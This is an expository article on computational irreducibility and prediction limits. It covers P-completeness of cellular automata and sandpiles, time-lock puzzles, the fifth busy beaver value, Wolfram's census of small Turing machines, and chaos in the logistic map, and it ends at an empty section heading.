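Theorists would have stronger evidence if they could link Rule 30 to problems they already have good reason to think are hard, as they have done for Rule 110. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal. Wolfram believes it is, but notes that it shows none of the separate, movable structures that made the proof for Rule 110 possible. Even a proof of universality would not show how hard it is to predict the centre column when the automaton starts from a single black cell.

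## What complexity theory proves about step-by-step work

Theorists have good evidence that Rule 110 and several models from physics have no fast parallel shortcut, but they have no comparable evidence for Rule 30. They have shown that Rule 110 and each of the physical models can carry out any computation of moderate length. A fast parallel method for predicting one of these systems would therefore work for all those computations, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

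### Problems that many processors can solve quickly

NC is the class of problems that parallel computers handle well. An NC algorithm may use a number of processors that grows as a fixed power of the input size n, but the number of rounds it takes can grow only as a fixed power of log n. When n is one million, (log₂ n)² is about 400.

Adding a list of numbers in pairs is one such method. Sorting also belongs to NC (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995, *Limits to Parallel Computation*). To sort 1,000 different numbers, a million processors can each compare one ordered pair, all at the same time. For each number, a thousand of them then count how many other numbers are smaller. This count takes ten rounds and gives the number's place in the sorted list.

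Some searches that look serial also belong to NC. Suppose one-way roads join a thousand towns, and the question is whether any route leads from one town to another. Following the roads one at a time could take 999 steps. Moore and Nilsson's *The Computational Complexity of Sandpiles* describes a method based on doubling. A computer starts with a table showing which towns can be reached from each town by one road. It uses that table to make one for routes of at most two roads, then four, and so on, so ten doublings cover every possible route. A billion processors, one for each combination of start, stopover and destination, could finish in about 110 rounds.

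Doubling stops working if the question changes slightly. Suppose two things must combine to make a third, as when two chemicals react, and the question is whether a given stock can yield a given product. The product may then depend on a branching tree of ingredients instead of a single chain, and nobody knows a fast parallel method for the general case.

### The circuit value problem

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time. Every yes-or-no problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the parallel processors in turn and still finish in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that P contains anything outside NC, but the P-complete problems are the best candidates. A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. If any P-complete problem were in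 NC, every problem in P would be in NC too.

The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a Boolean circuit from its inputs. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that work on 0s and 1s. An AND gate gives 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 when at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. One processor can work through the gates in order. Extra processors can evaluate gates at the same level simultaneously, but each level depends on the results of earlier ones.

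Any computation in P can be turned into a circuit of this kind, because computers consist of such gates. If a program runs for t steps, an engineer could lay out t copies of the computer's circuitry, each feeding the next, and read the program's answer from the last copy. A fast parallel method for circuit value would therefore speed up every polynomial-time program. Greenlaw and colleagues compare it to an interpreter that could run arbitrary code in highly parallel form. Compilers that tried to parallelize code automatically in the 1990s usually sped it up by no more than 5 to 10 times.

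They give three further reasons to believe that P and NC differ. The known speed-ups that apply to all programs are small, the large ones work only for weak kinds of machine, and some natural approaches to a general speed-up provably fail.

### Building a circuit into an automaton

A theorist can show that an automaton is hard to predict by building an arbitrary circuit into its starting state. Moore did this for majority-vote automata. In the three-dimensional version, a cell's next value is 1 if at least four cells among itself and its six nearest neighbours are 1.

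A wire in this automaton is a long trough of 0s with a floor and two walls made of 1s. Each cell in the trough has three neighbours with value 1, one in the floor and one in each wall, so it stays 0. If one trough cell becomes 1, the next cell along has four such neighbours and becomes 1 a step later, so the change travels down the wire. A wire whose cells become 1 stands for "true", and one whose cells stay 0 stands for "false". The walls and floor never change, because each of their cells always belongs to a local majority of 1s.

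A gate is a cell where three wires meet. The central cell of an AND gate starts with two neighbours of value 1, so it needs signals from two wires to reach the required four. The central cell of an OR gate starts with three, so it needs only one signal. An OR gate can also split one wire into two. Signals need not arrive together, because a wire stays on once it has switched on.

The automaton cannot contain a NOT gate, since adding 1s to its starting state can never turn a later 1 into a 0. But evaluating circuits made only of AND and OR gates is still P-complete. NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b), so a designer can push each NOT back through the circuit until it reaches the inputs, and flip those inputs instead.

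The finished starting state has one cell that eventually becomes 1 exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Anyone who could quickly predict that cell for every starting state could therefore quickly evaluate every circuit.

Moore's construction needs three dimensions so that wires can pass over each other. In two dimensions the wires cannot cross, and circuits with neither crossings nor NOT gates can be evaluated in NC, so the proof fails. Moore left that case open. In one dimension prediction is easy, because any block of two or more equal cells is permanent and the alternating stretches between blocks shrink from their ends at a fixed speed.

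### Rule 110, lattice gases and sandpiles

The proof that Rule 110, a one-dimensional cellular automaton, is universal did not immediately show that it was hard to predict. In the original proof, Rule 110 simulates a Turing machine through a chain of simpler string-rewriting systems. One stage wrote numbers in unary, so that 1,000 became a thousand marks, and this made the simulation exponentially slow. In t steps, Rule 110 might simulate only about log t steps of the Turing machine, which a predictor could compute directly.

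In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006), Neary and Woods removed the exponential delay and so proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), their construction simulates t steps of a Turing machine in about t³ log t steps. The starting row has the input in the middle, one fixed pattern repeating forever to its left, and another to its right. In their survey *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), Neary and Woods describe Rule 110 as the simplest automaton with a P-complete prediction problem. Earlier proofs for one-dimensional automata with nearest-neighbour rules needed at least four states per cell, while Rule 110 has two.

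In these results, the number of steps t counts towards the size of the input, as if t were written in unary. Direct simulation takes time exponential in the number of digits in t.

Lattice gases are automata in which particles move along a grid and collide, and physicists use some of them to simulate fluids. Moore and Nordahl's *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves this result in two dimensions for two of these models, HPP and FHP III. In HPP, the presence of a particle stands for "true". Particles that meet at right angles pass through each other, so signals can cross on a flat grid. Two particles that meet head-on turn by 90 degrees, and suitably timed collisions produce AND and NOT gates.

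How hard it is to predict the sandpile model can depend on the dimension. Each cell of a d-dimensional grid holds some grains of sand, and a cell with 2d or more topples, sending one grain to each of its 2d neighbours. Moore and Nilsson proved that predicting where the sand finally settles is P-complete in three or more dimensions. In three dimensions, a cell topples at six grains, so a row of cells with five grains each acts as a wire, in which toppling the first cell topples the rest in turn. A junction with four grains acts as an AND gate, and one with five acts as an OR gate.

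In one dimension, they found a method in NC that takes on the order of (log n)³ rounds. The simplest case also has a serial shortcut. In the row 0111121110, where a cell topples at two grains, the avalanche spreads out from the 2 and back, leaving a single 0. Toppling never moves the sand's centre of mass, so the final 0 must be at position 1 + 10 − 6 = 5, where 1 and 10 are the positions of the original 0s and 6 is the position of the 2. We can therefore find the final row, 1111011111, without simulating the avalanche.

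The complexity of predicting standard two-dimensional sandpiles, where a cell sends grains to its four or eight nearest neighbours, is still open. An earlier proof, recalled in *Non-Uniform and Weighted Crossing Gates in Two-Dimensional Sandpiles* (Concha-Vega, Loubière and Perrot, 2026), showed that signals cannot cross in these sandpiles. This blocks the usual proof of P-completeness, but nobody has found a fast algorithm either. The 2026 paper shows that crossings become possible on the eight-neighbour grid if cells send extra grains in certain directions, but that no such change helps on the four-neighbour grid. *Timed Prediction Problem for Sandpile Models* (2025) adds a time step to the input of the prediction problem and proves that this version is P-complete for several new kinds of two-dimensional sandpile.

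| System | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | P-complete | – | – |
| HPP and FHP III lattice gases | – | P-complete | – |
| Majority vote | In NC | Left open by Moore | P-complete |
| Standard sandpile | In NC | Open | P-complete |

### Limits of P-completeness

All of these results depend on P and NC being different. If the two classes turned out to be equal, every problem in P would have a fast parallel method, and a proof that a problem is P-complete would not show that it needs many serial steps.

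These proofs also concern the worst case. Their starting states are carefully built circuits, and a random starting state will almost never contain a large working one. Rule 110 is universal, but a row that starts all white stays white forever. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many problems in machine learning are inherently serial, but acknowledges that a parallel method may still handle most of the instances that arise in practice. In physics, diffusion-limited aggregation, in which wandering particles stick to a growing cluster, is P-complete, but Moore and Nordahl cite a parallel algorithm that is substantially faster on average than step-by-step simulation.

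For the same reason, even a proof that predicting Rule 30 is P-complete would not settle the third prize problem. That problem always starts from a single black cell, so the starting row can't be used to encode a circuit.

A P-complete result can also depend on asking for one particular answer when another would do. One way to pack items into bins is to take them from largest to smallest and put each in the first bin with room. Finding the exact packing this method produces is P-complete, but Greenlaw and colleagues report an NC method that finds a different packing with the same guarantee of using at most about 11/9 of the smallest possible number of bins. Similarly, Gaussian elimination with partial pivoting, a standard way of solving linear equations, is inherently serial if P and NC differ, but other methods solve the same equations in NC.

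Even in the worst case, P-completeness makes only very large speed-ups unlikely. If a simulation takes a million rounds, a method in NC might take a few hundred or a few thousand. P-completeness makes such a method unlikely for large inputs in general, but it doesn't exclude a method whose rounds grow as the square root of the number in the simulation, which would take about 1,000 here.

Condon (1994), in *A theory of strict P-completeness*, developed a way to study these partial speed-ups. A polynomial speed-up divides the time by some fixed power of the input size. She looked for problems where any further polynomial speed-up over the best parallel methods would give every problem in P a polynomial speed-up. One is circuit value for square circuits, which are as deep as they are wide. A square circuit with n gates has √n levels, so evaluating them one at a time takes about √n rounds.

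Moore and Nordahl used her result to limit the speed-up for lattice gases. Their construction turns a square circuit with n gates into a gas that runs for about n steps. If a feasible parallel computer could predict t steps of the gas in t^0.4 rounds, it could evaluate the circuit in about n^0.4 rounds, fewer than √n. So no exponent below 1/2 is possible unless every problem in P has a polynomial speed-up. They conjecture that the exponent is 1, so that no method is much faster than simulation, but exponents between 1/2 and 1 have not been ruled out.

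### Results that need no assumption

Complexity theory has unconditional proofs that some problems require many steps. Under the time hierarchy theorem, a computer with substantially more time can solve problems that it could not solve with less. The proof uses a program D that reads the text of another program, runs that program on its own text for up to T steps, and returns the opposite answer. Suppose another program computed the same answers as D in fewer than T steps. Given its own text, that program would finish within D's limit of T steps, so D would return the opposite answer, contradicting the assumption that the two programs always agree. D itself needs only somewhat more than T steps, to cover the overhead of running another program and counting its steps.

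The theorem implies that no method can answer every question of the form "Does this program answer yes within t steps?" in time polynomial in the question's length. The question is short even when the run is long, because t is written in ordinary digits. In the worst case, the work must grow almost as fast as t. The bound is slightly weaker for Rule 110, which can simulate other computers with only a polynomial slowdown: the worst-case work of predicting it must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of t. Without the limit of t steps, the question becomes the halting problem, which is undecidable.

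These results are the closest thing to a proof of irreducibility for a whole class of questions, but they don't identify a particular program or starting state that anyone would want to ask about. They also measure the total work required rather than how much of it must be done in sequence. Nobody has proved without assumptions that any problem in P is inherently serial.

*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves unconditionally that any computation that takes t steps on a multitape Turing machine can run in memory proportional to √(t log t). The best previous bound, about fifty years old, was t/log t. For a million steps, these expressions come to about 4,500 and 50,000. It follows that some explicit problems solvable in memory proportional to n need nearly n² steps. This result too concerns work and memory, and does not show that the steps must happen one after another.

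With enough processors, any long computation can be sped up greatly by running it in parallel. *Speedups of deterministic machines by synchronous parallel machines* (Tompa and Dymond, 1985) showed that a parallel computer can finish a T-step computation in on the order of √T rounds. Extending the look-up tables described earlier for Rule 30 helps show how. Suppose a one-tape Turing machine runs for a million steps. In any 1,000 steps, it can reach at most 2,001 cells. For each possible pattern of those cells, a separate processor could simulate the next 1,000 steps, with all the processors running at the same time. The parallel computer would then need only 1,000 successive look-ups to cover the million steps.

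If each cell holds a 0 or a 1, the table needs more than 10⁶⁰² entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. With a polynomial number of processors, the general speed-up is far smaller. Williams, in *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits*, reduced a computation of t steps to on the order of t/log t rounds. That speed-up is a factor of about log t, which grows by only one each time t doubles. Saying that a problem "must" be solved serially therefore means that no feasible amount of hardware would remove most of the serial steps.

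### Repeated squaring and time-lock puzzles

Cryptographers sometimes want a computation to take a long time even for someone with many processors. P-completeness is of little use to them, because they need typical instances to be hard and even a tenfold speed-up could matter. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed computing x^(2^t) mod n for this purpose. This is the remainder when x^(2^t) is divided by n, the product of two large secret primes.

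After t squarings, x has been raised to the power 2^t. Repeated squaring was the shortcut for compound interest, but here the exponent is so large that even repeated squaring takes t steps, each needing the result of the previous one.

When n = 77, x = 2 and t = 10, squaring x ten times and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can avoid the ten squarings. Euler's theorem lets them reduce exponents of 2 modulo (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

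The maker of a puzzle knows the primes and can compute the answer this way almost at once. Everyone else has to do the squarings or find the primes, and no published method can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number with today's computers. (The remainders in the small example also repeat every four squarings, but for a large, well-chosen n the cycle is far too long to help.) Nobody has proved that the squarings are unavoidable. In 2020, Lior Rotem and Gil Segev gave some evidence that they are, by proving that any substantial speed-up using only general arithmetic operations modulo n would also yield a way to factor n. Their proof does not cover methods that exploit the digits of the numbers.

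In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of this kind called LCS35, named for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required about 80 trillion squarings modulo a number of more than 600 digits. He chose the number of squarings so that the puzzle would take about 35 years to solve, allowing for expected improvements in computers. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it in April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years. A team led by Simon Peffers was then close to a solution on specialized hardware, and expected its computation to take about two months in total.

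Both efforts performed every squaring, but they finished sooner than Rivest had planned because each squaring took much less time than he had expected. Multiplying two large numbers is a problem in NC, so the circuits in a chip can share the work of a single squaring even though the squarings have to happen in order. A time-lock puzzle can set a minimum number of serial steps if its assumptions hold, but the time those steps take depends on the hardware and software.

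Someone without the secret primes has no quick way to check an answer to a time-lock puzzle. Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Benjamin Fisch addressed this in 2018 by defining verifiable delay functions, which take a set number of serial steps to compute but have answers that anyone can check quickly. One use is a public lottery in which nobody can learn the result early enough to influence it. Krzysztof Pietrzak and Benjamin Wesolowski soon found separate ways to add short proofs to repeated squaring, so that a checker doesn't have to repeat the work.

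Other designs need fewer serial steps than their creators claimed. Sloth++, VeeDo and MinRoot repeatedly raise a number to a large fixed power e modulo a prime, and their designers assumed that each power needs at least log₂ e multiplications in sequence. In *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (2024), Alex Biryukov, Ben Fisch and colleagues showed that parallel processors can finish sooner. The power of a product equals the product of the powers, so many processors can search at once for a way to express the input in terms of small numbers whose powers are already in a table. Multiplying the stored values then takes fewer serial steps than computing the power directly.

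## Arbitrary programs and questions without a deadline

Running a program for a million steps shows its state at that point. But running it answers the question "Will this program ever stop?" only if it does stop. A program still running after a trillion steps might stop at the next step or run forever.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

No program can correctly answer the second question for every program. This result, the undecidability of the halting problem, goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936 and has a short proof. Suppose a program H could take the text of any program and an input, and always report correctly whether that program halts on that input. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program halts on its own text. D then loops forever if H reports "halts", and halts if H reports "never halts".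 When D receives its own text, it halts exactly when H reports that it doesn't. H is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as answering 0 for every input. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program answers 0 for every input. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, a programmer could write a program Q that ignores its input, runs P on x, and then answers 0. Q would answer 0 for every input if P halts on x, and would never answer otherwise. Running the checker on Q would therefore determine whether P halts on x, which would solve the halting problem.

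A similar argument shows that no method can tell for every program whether it will ever delete a file. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P in isolation and then deletes a file. Q deletes the file exactly when P halts, so a method that could always predict deletion would also solve the halting problem. But some questions remain easy. We can tell whether a program has more than 100 lines by reading it, and whether it takes more than 1,000 steps on a certain input by running it for up to 1,001.

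### Adding a deadline

"Does this program halt within T steps?" is always decidable, because running the program for T steps gives the answer. The difficulty is the cost. By the time hierarchy theorem, the worst-case work grows almost as fast as T, and so exponentially with the number of digits in T. (If T counts towards the size of the input instead, the problem is P-complete.)

At a billion steps per second, a run of 10¹⁰ steps takes ten seconds. A run of 10²⁰ steps takes about 3,200 years, although the question is only ten digits longer.

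### The fifth busy beaver value

For Turing machines of a fixed size, a single deadline is enough to settle whether they ever halt on a blank tape. There are only finitely many machines with n states and two symbols, so among those that halt, at least one runs longest. In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced S(n), the number of steps in that longest run. Any n-state machine that runs for more than S(n) steps will never halt. A program that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem for blank tapes. That problem is also undecidable, so no such program exists. Each S(n) is still a finite whole number, and by 1983 mathematicians had shown that the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

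*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that S(5) is 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after that many steps, and an ordinary computer can run it easily. The hard part was showing that every five-state machine still running at that point will run forever. In 1990, Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted that nobody would ever do it. An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, took up the problem in 2022. In 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof, which the proof-checking program Coq verified.

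A five-state machine has a table of ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry either gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or makes the machine halt. There are therefore 21¹⁰ (about 16.7 trillion) possible tables. Many of them differ only in entries the machine never uses or in the names of the states. The proof avoids most of this duplication by filling in an entry only when a machine first reaches it, which leaves 181,385,789 machines to settle.

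The halting machines were easy to identify, since all but 183 of them stop within 4,100 steps. Running the other 133 million for any number of steps could not show that they never halt, so that had to be proved.

One such proof concerns a program that starts with x = 0, keeps adding 2, and halts if x equals 7. Zero is even, adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, and 7 is odd, so the program never halts. The proof needs a set (here, the even numbers) that meets three conditions: it contains the starting state, every step from a state in the set leads to a state in the set, and no state in the set makes the program halt. The set may also contain states that the program never reaches, such as −4.

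The collaboration wrote programs called deciders, most of which search for a set of this kind. One of the most effective uses a small window on the tape, which might show the cell under the machine's head, the three cells on each side of it, and the machine's current state. With five states, there are 8 × 8 × 2 × 5 = 640 possible windows. The decider starts a list with the blank window and keeps adding every window that could follow from those already listed.

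Suppose a window has 011 on the left, 0 under the head and 100 on the right, and the machine is in state B. Following its table, the machine writes 1, moves right and enters state C. The next window has 111 on the left, 1 under the head and 00? on the right, where the question mark is a cell that was outside the old window. To fill it in, the decider uses a list of blocks it has recorded. Whenever the machine moves left, the decider records the three cells to the right of the head, because they stay unchanged until the head comes back. If the recorded blocks that begin with 00 are 000 and 001, the decider adds both versions of the new window.

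Eventually the decider finds a window in which the machine would halt, or it runs out of new windows. If it runs out, the machine never halts, because the list covers everything the machine could do. If it finds a halting window, it reports "unknown", because the machine might never reach that window.

Together, the methods settled every machine:

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine until it halts | 48,379,894 |
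| Detecting behaviour that repeats forever | 126,994,099 |
| Listing possible windows | 6,005,142 |
| Other deciders and reductions | 6,641 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

One of the last 13, called Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps. It then begins a pattern that repeats every 8,468,569,863 steps, each time shifted along the tape. At a billion steps per second, a direct simulation would take about 10³⁵ years to reach the start of that pattern. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found the pattern without simulating every step, using an accelerated simulator and further analysis, and Maja Kądziołka confirmed the result in Coq.

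Skelet #17 was the last machine to be solved. Its tape holds a list of whole numbers, and the machine halts only if the first two are 0 and all the others are even. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proves that this never happens. The Coq proof for this machine alone uses a different argument and is almost 7,000 lines long.

### Six states and beyond

Even some six-state machines that halt run for far too many steps to simulate. The current record holder halts after more steps than a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Only mathematical analysis can show that it halts.

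Nobody has proved whether some other six-state machines halt. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by 1.5 and rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if, at any point, it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, halting becomes less likely as the sequence grows. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimated probability of halting below one in 10²²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But they expect a proof to be very hard, because the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a similar sequence.

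A predictor that gives probabilities could therefore assign Antihydra a halting probability close to zero without running it to the end or proving anything. Such estimates assume that the sequence behaves like a random one. A poor probabilistic model assigns a halting probability of 1 to some machines that provably never halt.

### Proving things about ordinary software

Program verification applies the same kind of reasoning to practical software. A programmer states a condition, called an invariant, and proves that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it. If the invariant rules out an error, that error can never occur, however long the program runs and whatever input it receives. In 2009, for example, a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. The proof assumed that the compiler,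 the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly.

Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the team had to prove something about only one program and could design it with the proof in mind. Automatic checking tools must handle programs that other people wrote, so some failures are unavoidable. The tools can report "unknown", as the busy beaver deciders do, or give false alarms.

No guardrail can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do harm. A guardrail could instead accept only code that comes with a proof of safety, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But it would then reject many harmless programs whose safety nobody has proved.

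### Wolfram's census of small machines

The busy beaver work concerns only whether machines halt. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (January 2026), Wolfram asked how quickly small machines compute their outputs and whether others could compute the same outputs faster. He examined all 2,985,984 Turing machines with three states and two colours (symbols). Each machine starts at the right-hand end of a number written in binary. It halts if its head moves off that end, and the digits left on the tape are its output. A machine that halts for every input therefore computes a function from whole numbers to whole numbers.

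By Wolfram's count, about 1.46 million of these machines always halt, and they compute 18,429 different functions. The first figure is an estimate because no finite test can show that a machine halts for every input. Machine 1955095 halts for every input up to 41 but runs forever on 42, and another first fails to halt at 151. Wolfram's estimate could be wrong about machines that first fail to halt on an input above 2 million, or that halt only after more than 100 million steps.

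Wolfram calls about 13,000 of the machines isolates, meaning that no essentially different three-state machine computes the same function. Since no such machine can compute an isolate's function faster, he calls the function computationally irreducible with respect to machines of that size. He concludes that irreducibility in this restricted sense is very common among small machines.

Isolates account for a large share of the functions but for less than 2 per cent of the machines that always halt, because many machines compute the same few functions. For example, 210,792 of these machines return their input, some in constant time and some in exponential time.

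Wolfram's test gives proven lower limits on running time, which are rare in complexity theory, but only by comparing programs within a small, fixed set. A function can lack a faster program in such a set just because the set has so few programs. In the extreme case of one-state machines, eight of the 16 always halt, and each computes a different function, so all eight functions are irreducible by this test. Wolfram notes, however, that each of them has a simple formula.

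Machine 1342057, a three-state machine, has the same problem. It is an isolate, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of digits in the input. But its output is the input plus a correction that repeats every 16 numbers, so anyone can find the correction by looking up the input's last four binary digits in a 16-row table.

Adding one state to the machine removes the difficulty. Of the 4.3 billion four-state machines, 2,220 compute this function, and one of them takes at most 7 steps on large inputs. In 7 steps, the head can move three cells to the left and return past its starting point, so it reads exactly the four digits that matter. The exponential time resulted from the limit on program size. Zwirn's definition allows programs of any size, so it would not count this function as irreducible.

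Machine 600720 is a better candidate. Its running times are the longest Wolfram found among three-state machines, including 315,391 steps for the input 34. He found formulas for its output on some special inputs, but no general formula. Another 1,602 machines with four states compute the same function, and none is substantially faster. This result is stronger evidence than being an isolate, although it rules out substantially faster programs only up to one extra state. Wolfram expects that more and more functions will turn out to have no significantly faster program as the permitted size grows, but he has not proved it.

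### An earlier search for shortcuts

*Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) reports an apparently opposite result for the same three-state machines. The researchers ran every machine for up to 1,000 steps on each input from 0 to 20, written in unary with the number x as a row of x + 1 ones. If a machine had not halted on all 21 inputs by then, they gave its known results to a Mathematica function that searches for a formula behind a sequence of numbers, and used the formula to predict the missing results. They then ran the machines for longer to check the predictions.

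A prediction counted as correct only if it gave the right output, running time and amount of tape used for every input. After the researchers improved the predictor and extended the runs to 2 million steps, it failed on only 8 of 1,684 selected machines, or 0.47 per cent. All eight had very long running times and outputs that grew extremely fast. The slowest needed 894,481,409 steps to finish.

The two studies looked for shortcuts in different ways. For his test of irreducibility, Wolfram compared each machine only with others of the same size. When he later searched the four-state machines, he found shortcuts for some functions that had passed the test. Zenil and colleagues used a large mathematical software package that could recognize many kinds of formula. Machine 599063 is among the hard cases in both studies.

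A formula that fits 21 values can fail on the 22nd, so the low failure rate does not mean that 99.5 per cent of small machines are reducible. The machines that Wolfram found halting on every input up to 41 or 150 show that a pattern can break even later. The eight failures are not evidence of irreducibility either, since the predictor may have lacked the right kind of formula. Small machines are also a poor sample of the programs people write. But a researcher who meets an unfamiliar small machine has good reason to look for a formula before running it for a billion steps.

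### What undecidability adds

Undecidability limits methods that must work for infinitely many programs. A particular program, started on a particular input, either halts or doesn't, so either "print yes" or "print no" is a program that gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Irreducibility also limits only general methods, since for any single question about Rule 30 there is a program that just prints the stored answer.

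A general method that never gives a wrong answer about whether a program halts must fail to answer for some programs. More computing time can reduce the number of these failures but cannot eliminate them.

A particular set of axioms can also be too weak to settle whether an individual program halts. Researchers have built a 748-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. A mathematician willing to assume stronger axioms can prove it.

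The difficulty of a question without a deadline has little to do with whether the process is irreducible. For example, a process could show at step n whether the nth even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One can find its result at step one trillion by testing only the trillionth such number. But Goldbach's conjecture, that the process will never show "no", has been open since 1742. In Rule 30, by contrast, nobody knows a shortcut for the centre column, but one line of reasoning proves that the pattern that grows from a single black cell will never stop spreading.

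## Chaotic systems and weather forecasts

The logistic map starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, 0.3 becomes 0.043, while 0.301 becomes 0.620. A process is chaotic if it magnifies small differences in this way while its states stay within fixed bounds.

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict from imperfect measurements, while irreducibility limits how quickly anyone can compute later states, even when they know the starting state exactly. A process can have either property without the other.

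### Lyapunov exponents and forecast horizons

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which a small difference between two starting states grows or shrinks. After t steps, a difference of size δ has become about δe^(λt), so it grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. For a rule f with one variable, λ is the average of ln|f′(x)| over the states x in the run. For the logistic map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69, so small differences double at each step on average.

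When the state consists of many numbers, a matrix J replaces the slope and shows how each number in the next state responds to each number in the present one. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) defines λ as the limit of (1/T) ln‖J_T … J₂J₁‖ as the number of steps T grows. Here J_T … J₂J₁ is the product of the matrices for all the steps, and ‖J_T … J₂J₁‖ is the largest factor by which that product stretches any small disturbance.

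A process can have a positive exponent without being chaotic. In a savings account that earns 5 per cent a year, an error of one dollar also grows by 5 per cent a year, so λ is ln 1.05, or about 0.05. But the balance grows at the same rate, so the error stays the same percentage of it. In a bounded process, by contrast, a growing error eventually becomes as large as the whole range of possible states.

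The forecast horizon, the time until the error grows too large, is about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), where δ is the initial error and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. For the logistic map, an initial error of 0.001 grows to the full range of 1 after about ln 1,000 / ln 2 ≈ 10 steps, as in the example above. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would add only about ten steps.

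Rounding has the same effect as measurement error, and *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) applies the same formula to predictors with finite precision. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 53 binary digits, so a standard simulation of the logistic map no longer resembles the exact run after fifty or sixty steps, even if both start from the same value.

### A chaotic process with a shortcut

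The logistic map x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 − x_n) has a formula for any later state, x_n = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀). If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ.

Each step doubles u = θ/π, which moves its binary digits one place to the left. The digit that crosses the binary point no longer matters because sin² repeats whenever θ increases by π. The map therefore loses one binary digit of its starting state at every step. The value of x after 1,000 steps, to two decimal places, depends on roughly the first 1,010 binary digits of the starting value of u.

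If the starting value is exactly 0.3, a computer can calculate those digits and jump straight to step 1,000. But if 0.3 is a measurement accurate to three decimal places, nobody knows the digits after about the tenth, so the formula can't be used to predict step 1,000.

The logistic map is chaotic but not irreducible, because the formula takes less work than direct simulation. Both need the extra digits, but simulation has to carry them through 1,000 successive multiplications, while the formula needs one square root, one arcsine and one sine at that precision. With fast methods, the formula reduces the total work from at least the order of n² to slightly more than the order of n. Many processors can share that work, so the number of steps that must run in sequence falls much further.

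The shortcut also depends on which operations a computer may use. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) recounts a 1975 result by Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung that parallel processors can greatly speed up linear recurrences but not, in general, recurrences built from rational functions of degree above one.

The logistic map has degree two, so after n steps x_n is a polynomial of degree 2ⁿ in x₀. One multiplication can at most double the degree, so a computer limited to basic arithmetic on x₀ needs at least n rounds. The formula avoids this limit because it uses sines and arcsines, which are not rational functions. Most chaotic processes have no known formula of this kind.

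### Irreducibility without chaos

Unlike a chaotic system, a digital computer suppresses small disturbances. Its chips represent 0 and 1 by two ranges of voltage, and each gate pushes a slightly wrong voltage back towards the correct one, so an engineer with an imperfect voltmeter can still read the state exactly. But the computer can run Rule 30 or a time-lock puzzle, and nobody knows a shortcut for either.

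However, a disturbance large enough to flip a bit in Rule 30 can alter a widening region of later rows. The same is true of Rule 90, which has a shortcut, so sensitivity to flipped bits is not evidence of irreducibility either.

| | Shortcut known | No shortcut known |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors grow | Logistic map | Equations of the atmosphere |
| Small errors shrink | Cooling cup of coffee | Computer running Rule 30 |

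### Guessing a whole run and correcting it

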